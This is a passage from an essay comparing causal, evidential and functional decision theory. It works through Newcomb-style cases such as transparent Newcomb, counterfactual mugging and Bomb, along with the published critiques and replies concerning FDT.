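Here V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph showing what depends on what. The expression "do" means setting a variable to a chosen value and recalculating only what depends on it in the graph. In CDT the agent sets its physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged, while in FDT it sets the output of its decision function, which changes the prediction too.

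The formulas also handle the observation x differently. A follower of CDT discards every possibility that conflicts with x. In FDT's formula, x appears only in the name of the variable you set, where it specifies which output of your function you are choosing, so possibilities that conflict with x keep their original probabilities.

Both differences matter in transparent Newcomb. Take Yudkowsky and Soares's rule and a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, and let q be the probability that you would take both boxes on seeing it empty. When you see the million, you compare two outputs:

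- **One box:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- **Both boxes:** 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Taking one box is far better whatever q is. Oddly, you make this comparison while you can see the million, yet when you consider taking both boxes, you imagine a world in which you would probably have seen an empty box.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss counterfactual mugging, but their formula can be applied to it. When Omega asks for $100 after tails, you set your function's output for that situation and leave the coin at even odds. Paying is then worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, the same as before the toss, so you pay. This result depends on leaving your observation of tails out of the calculation. If you included it, you would be certain of tails and would refuse. One line of the paper's working for transparent Newcomb does include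 the observation made in that problem, but this looks like a slip, since the general formula and the arithmetic both leave it out.

FDT also differs from EDT in cases where the tickle defence doesn't help. Suppose you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether it is true. She writes to you asking for $1,000 only if the house is sound and you will pay, or if it is infested and you won't. Once you have her letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so followers of EDT pay, however well they know themselves. But whether the house has termites doesn't depend on your decision function. Your willingness to pay affects only when you get the letter, so followers of both FDT and CDT refuse.

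The table shows what a follower of each theory does in the five cases. The transparent Newcomb row uses Yudkowsky and Soares's rule and covers the case where the follower sees the million.

| Case | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
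| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Transparent Newcomb | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after losing the toss | Refuses | Refuses | No general answer in 2009 | Pays | Pays |

TDT's entry for transparent Newcomb is an inference from the hitchhiker case, which has the same structure under this rule.

### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

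A decision function has only one output for a given input. If yours returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 do not add up to 7,336. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and FDT requires one for every option you do not take. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so you cannot work out what would happen from logic alone.

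Soares and Fallenstein show how this can go wrong in a version of UDT that looks for proofs. The algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that provably leads to each one. Suppose you use it to find the best choice for a trivial program that can return High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but always returns Low. Since the program provably does not return Medium, the statement "if it returns Medium, it gets 3" has a false condition and is also provable. The search may therefore name Medium as the best choice. The search avoids this error when it is choosing its own policy. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it would go on to choose that policy, which is impossible if its axioms are consistent. But it still needs a proof of what each good policy leads to, and in a world with chance events there may be no such proof.

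Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on her function. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has a general method for inferring subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An agent would have to recognise her own algorithm even when written in another programming language, and know how her choice bears on programs that only roughly resemble hers.

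The verdicts in the table therefore rely on graphs that people drew by hand. In Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the agent's function to the prediction, and in the smoking lesion they draw no arrow from the function to the cancer. Those choices seem reasonable, but other cases are less clear. Neal's statistical predictor, for instance, doesn't run anything like your decision function, though she learned her statistics from people who may reason much as you do. The definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't settle whether to draw an arrow from your function to her prediction.

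Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that supposition may well be a contradiction. The comparison is limited, because mathematicians do this while they are unsure of the answer, but a follower of FDT may already know that she will take one box and must still work out what would happen if her function returned "both boxes".

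The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has asked why the supposition must be a mathematical falsehood. You could instead suppose that you were someone who decides differently, which is false but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which you ask what would happen if you ran a different function. They reply that this gains nothing, because the predictor is modelling your actual function and you would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. This reply seems weak for Newcomb's problem. If you had been a different sort of person yesterday, the predictor would have studied that person and made a different forecast, without any mathematical contradiction. The reply is stronger where two agents have arrived at the same function independently, because if one had been different, the other would have stayed the same. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Schwarz's alternative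 might therefore give different answers depending on how the twins came to be alike, which is left unspecified.

An agent can take one box without solving any of this if its designers tell it how the prediction depends on its policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent. Infra-Bayesian agents can consider a range of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and they choose the policy with the best worst-case expected value. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent, which is also EDT's threshold for these prizes. But its designers had given it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn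 and no uncertainty to which it could apply its worst-case rule. It took one box because they had written the link between policy and prediction into its model of the world, whereas a follower of FDT would have to discover that link for herself.

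## Do the cases show which theory is right?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that people who follow it do better than followers of CDT and EDT. This argument from utility has three premises:

1. In Newcomb's problem and cases like it, people who choose as FDT recommends end up richer than people who don't.
2. These problems are fair, so the extra money is not a reward for holding a particular theory.
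3. If one way of choosing makes people richer in fair problems, it is the rational way to choose.

If the argument works, nobody has to rely on intuitions about what the agent should do, because the money settles it.

### Who ends up richer

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz published his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which a philosophy journal had rejected. He objects that which theory does better depends on whom you compare. If two people have both received a blackmailer's letter, a CDT follower pays and escapes ruin, while an FDT follower refuses and is ruined. If two people both see a full box in transparent Newcomb, the CDT follower leaves with $1,000 more. FDT does better only if you also count how often its followers get such letters or see full boxes. Schwarz thinks an engineer designing an agent should count this. To test rationality, he prefers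 to compare results across many problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but he admits he can't prove that his test is better.

Even if you average over everyone, FDT does best only with some predictors. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. One-boxers, who are mostly Scots, will be richer on average. But a forecast based on nationality doesn't seem to depend on your decision function, so FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes. Neal makes the same point about his own predictor, who works from statistics, arguing that if "why ain'cha rich?" counts against CDT there, it counts equally against FDT.

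A LessWrong contributor replied in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) that taking two boxes is right in the Scottish case. This answer is consistent, but anyone who gives it can no longer infer that the richer group chose rationally. They must count only the money that depends on the agent's decision function, and a follower of CDT can equally insist on counting only the money that the act causes.

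MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which predictions depend on your function. His example is a foreign calculator whose display has a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours seems to depend on what the sign means to its users. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both machines work out the same sum and one then changes the sign, whatever anyone takes it to mean. This may answer the calculator example, but it doesn't help with a predictor whose model of you is only roughly right.

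Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a more exact measure of success. Imagine a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education. The theory's score is the average utility that people would then receive. In Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the predictor expects someone to take both boxes if everyone follows CDT, and q the same probability if everyone follows EDT. The scores are:

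- **CDT:** $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000
- **EDT:** (1 − q) × $1,000,000

CDT scores higher than EDT if p − q, the increase in the chance of a one-box forecast when the policy-maker imposes EDT rather than CDT, is less than 0.001. A predictor who looks only at age, sex and education would make the same forecasts whichever theory was imposed, so CDT would score higher. A predictor who reads brain activity could adjust her forecasts to the theory, and EDT would probably score higher. Sjölander does not assess FDT by name, but shows that any theory that always recommends taking one box scores the same as EDT, provided the predictor treats theories with the same recommendation alike.

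This makes the first premise precise. However, it concerns which theory to promote, and Parfit could agree that the policy-maker should promote a theory whose followers sometimes act irrationally. Sjölander also assumes that people act independently, so the measure does not yet cover the twin prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether the problems are fair

Two-boxers have long had an answer to the objection that they end up poorer than one-boxers. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". On this view, two-boxers could not have chosen to get the million, because it was not in front of them when they chose. Joyce gave a similar reply in 1999.

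Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, gives the example of an observer who puts $1 million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people take one box and green-eyed people take two, the one-boxers get rich, but only because of their eye color. Each would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers get rich because they have the neural property she rewards.

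Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people only for what she expects them to do, however they reach their decision. Newcomb's problem therefore differs from Yudkowsky's story about choosing in alphabetical order, because you only have to be someone who will predictably take one box. People can decide how many boxes to take, whereas they can't decide to have blue eyes. A two-boxer will reply that the scan is over by the time you decide.

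Still, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. They give the example of a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their name for a follower of FDT. The game seems fair because it treats everyone who performs the same act alike, but Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. They would rather compare her result with that of a follower of CDT who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They know of no general way to find such a matching game, and there may not always be one.

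Schwarz adds that two-boxers can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, observes that for almost any two theories, someone can devise cases in which one does better on average than the other. Unless both sides accept the same definition of fairness, each can dismiss as unfair the cases in which its theory does worse.

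Lewis conceded that the argument ends in a standoff. A predictor might announce that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. But the announcement would give that choice the higher expected value and so make it rational under EDT, which makes the scenario contradictory. A one-boxer can therefore consistently deny that anyone could expect to get rich by choosing irrationally.

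Wells looks for a case that gives everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has set a light according to the box's contents and her forecast of whether you will pay for it, and you can pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. A follower of EDT knows that if she sees the light, she will treat paying for the box as evidence that it holds the cheque, and so will pay. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

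A follower of FDT would do the same as a follower of CDT, because the coin doesn't depend on anyone's decision. The case therefore counts against EDT but can't be used to choose between FDT and CDT.

### A good disposition and a rational act

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if FDT does make people richer in fair problems, it would be strange to call another theory correct. They argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that nobody should have to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she adopts the "correct" theory and does worse.

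MacAskill replies that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in, and that this is a different question from which acts are right. In chess, likewise, checkmate decides who wins, but players follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing out the queen too early. He suggests using CDT to judge both acts and characters. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act, even though it is better to be someone who cooperates if other people can tell what sort of person you are. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that FDT aims to maximize utility over an agent's lifetime and says this is what MIRI needs for AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that FDT is the right account of rational choice, a claim that needs further argument.

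Schwarz likewise separates having a good disposition from acting rationally. He adds that you can often get the good behaviour without FDT by changing what the agent cares about. If a follower of CDT cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as her own, she has reason to cooperate. If she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, she will refuse a blackmailer. This is useful to a designer, but it doesn't settle what a selfish twin should do.

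Schwarz's Procreation case is meant to show that following FDT can also be a bad disposition. You are deciding whether to have children and know that having them would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably have had none, and you would not exist. You prefer a miserable life to no life, so FDT recommends having children. A follower of CDT in your position has none and lives much better. Schwarz objects that FDT requires you to suppose that its recommendation is different for everyone who follows it, including your father, and not only that your own disposition is different.

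A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that if each father's choice had to match his child's, the story would need an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz answered that the match need only be probable. A defender of FDT could instead say that people who would refuse to have children are less likely to have been born, and that this counts against refusing. On that view, following FDT gives you a better chance of existing but a worse life if you do exist. Whether that counts as doing better depends on whether never being born is a loss.

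### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to predict your choice, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

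CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. To see what FDT recommends, let D be the sum of money whose loss you would consider as bad as burning to death. Before you know what you will find, the average costs are:

- Being someone who takes Left despite the bomb: D / 10²⁴
- Being someone who takes Right: $100

Under FDT, you should therefore take the bomb unless you consider death worse than losing $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's yearly economic output. Hardly anyone can claim to value life that highly, since people routinely accept far greater risks of death to save less than $100. This recommendation assumes that the simulation saw the note and the bomb, which MacAskill does not specify. A commenter on his post pointed out that if the simulation saw no bomb, your response to a bomb could not have affected the prediction, and an updateless agent would take Right.

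MacAskill says that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. The principle also forbids paying Parfit's driver once you are safely in the city, so although it sounds hard to deny, anyone who thinks that payment is rational cannot use it against FDT.

The decision theorist Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, thinks you should judge a choice by the expected value it had before you saw the note. By that standard, criticizing the choice of Left is like criticizing a good bet because it lost. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* compares it to calling passengers fools for boarding a plane that crashed. But the gambler and the passengers can no longer change their choices, whereas you can still pay $100 and live after reading the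 note.

MacAskill objects that, by Demski's standard, you should order an avocado sandwich if you once expected to like it best, even after learning that you prefer hummus. Demski answers that the best plan from the start was to order whichever you turned out to prefer. This reply works for the sandwich, but in Bomb the best plan differs from the best act given what you now know, and the standard favours the plan without giving a critic a reason to favour it.

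Another reply is that you may be the simulation, as in Neal's argument for taking one box when the predictor simulates you. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a LessWrong post, makes this case with two identical white rooms. Omega tosses a coin to decide which room you wake up in. The box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You can't tell which room you are in, so you should take the box, and it is no use asking what you should do if the coin landed tails. Similarly, the simulated you sees the same note as the real you, so you can't tell which one you are. If the simulated you takes Left, nobody burns and the real you saves $100.

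The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives two answers in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know you aren't it. Second, a selfish simulation wouldn't care what happens to the real person. A further difficulty is that the odds that you are the simulation depend on which box you would take. If you would take Left, the real you almost never sees a bomb, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly simulated. If you would take Right, the real you and the simulation both see a bomb, so the odds are even. You therefore can't use those odds to choose a box without first assuming which one you would take.

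### What the intuitions are worth

People find Bomb persuasive because taking the bomb seems insane. Schwarz also calls it insane to refuse to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, but he grants that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove the other wrong from neutral premises. The dispute therefore depends largely on how far we can trust such reactions.

Many people would pay Parfit's driver but take both transparent boxes, although the payoffs have the same structure. A defender of FDT can say that the two-box intuition is unreliable because it disappears when the story changes. A two-boxer can say the same about the intuition that you should pay. That intuition may come from gratitude to the driver for saving your life and from a wish to keep your word, both of which the payoffs are supposed to leave out. At least one of the two reactions is mistaken, but we can't tell which from the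 mismatch alone.

Answers to counterfactual mugging may also depend on how the story is told. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of their environment and often made such offers. The page gives no survey figures. If he is right, defenders of paying can say that people refuse in the original story because it is strange. But regular offers change the problem, because paying now may lead Omega to expect payment next time. Each future game is worth an average of $4,950 to someone who pays, so a follower of CDT could pay too. If people knew they would never get another offer and agreed only because such offers sounded familiar, that influence would cast as much doubt on their agreement as on other people's refusal.

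Critics of FDT have the same problem with Bomb, because people who say they would pay the $100 may not believe the story. It is hard to believe in a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times, and someone who found the note would have good reason to suspect that the figure was wrong. If you value your life at $10 million and think the chance that she does no better than a coin toss is above about 1 in 50,000, then even by FDT you should take Right.

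Defenders of FDT can't respond by giving up on intuitions altogether. They reject EDT partly because it tells you not to smoke in the smoking lesion case, and that case is as artificial as Newcomb's problem.

### Acts, dispositions and commitments

The recent exchange returns to whether you can praise a disposition and condemn the act it produces. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that someone can be a one-boxer and still take two boxes when the time comes. Bentham's Bulldog agrees with Parfit that a disposition can be worth having even if the act it leads to is irrational.

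Bentham's Bulldog offers a case that is in one way harder for FDT than Bomb. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9 percent accurate then wakes only the people she expects to cut off one of their own legs, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years later. Under FDT, you should cut off your leg when the thirty years are up if you value being awake enough. Defenders can't dismiss this as an almost impossible error, because the predictor was right about nearly everyone who faces the choice and cuts off a leg. They can reply that these people have had thirty years of life that refusers almost never get. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, but with a greater sacrifice and a longer delay, so people who would pay the driver but keep the leg need to explain why those differences matter.

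In July 2026, another LessWrong contributor suggested treating FDT as advice about commitment rather than as a theory of rational choice. You would resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to bind yourself to do. You would then pay the driver, refuse the blackmailer and even take the bomb out of loyalty to that resolution, without having to believe that these acts were rational when you performed them. A two-boxer could accept this proposal, which is close to Parfit's view that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally.

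But the resolution can cause a better outcome only if you make it before the prediction. Someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem while standing in front of the boxes has no causal reason to make it, because the predictor has already made its prediction. FDT still tells her to take one box. The contributor thinks this difference hardly matters for people, since almost nobody has been predicted in such detail. It does matter for the original dispute, which is about what she should do once the boxes are in front of her.
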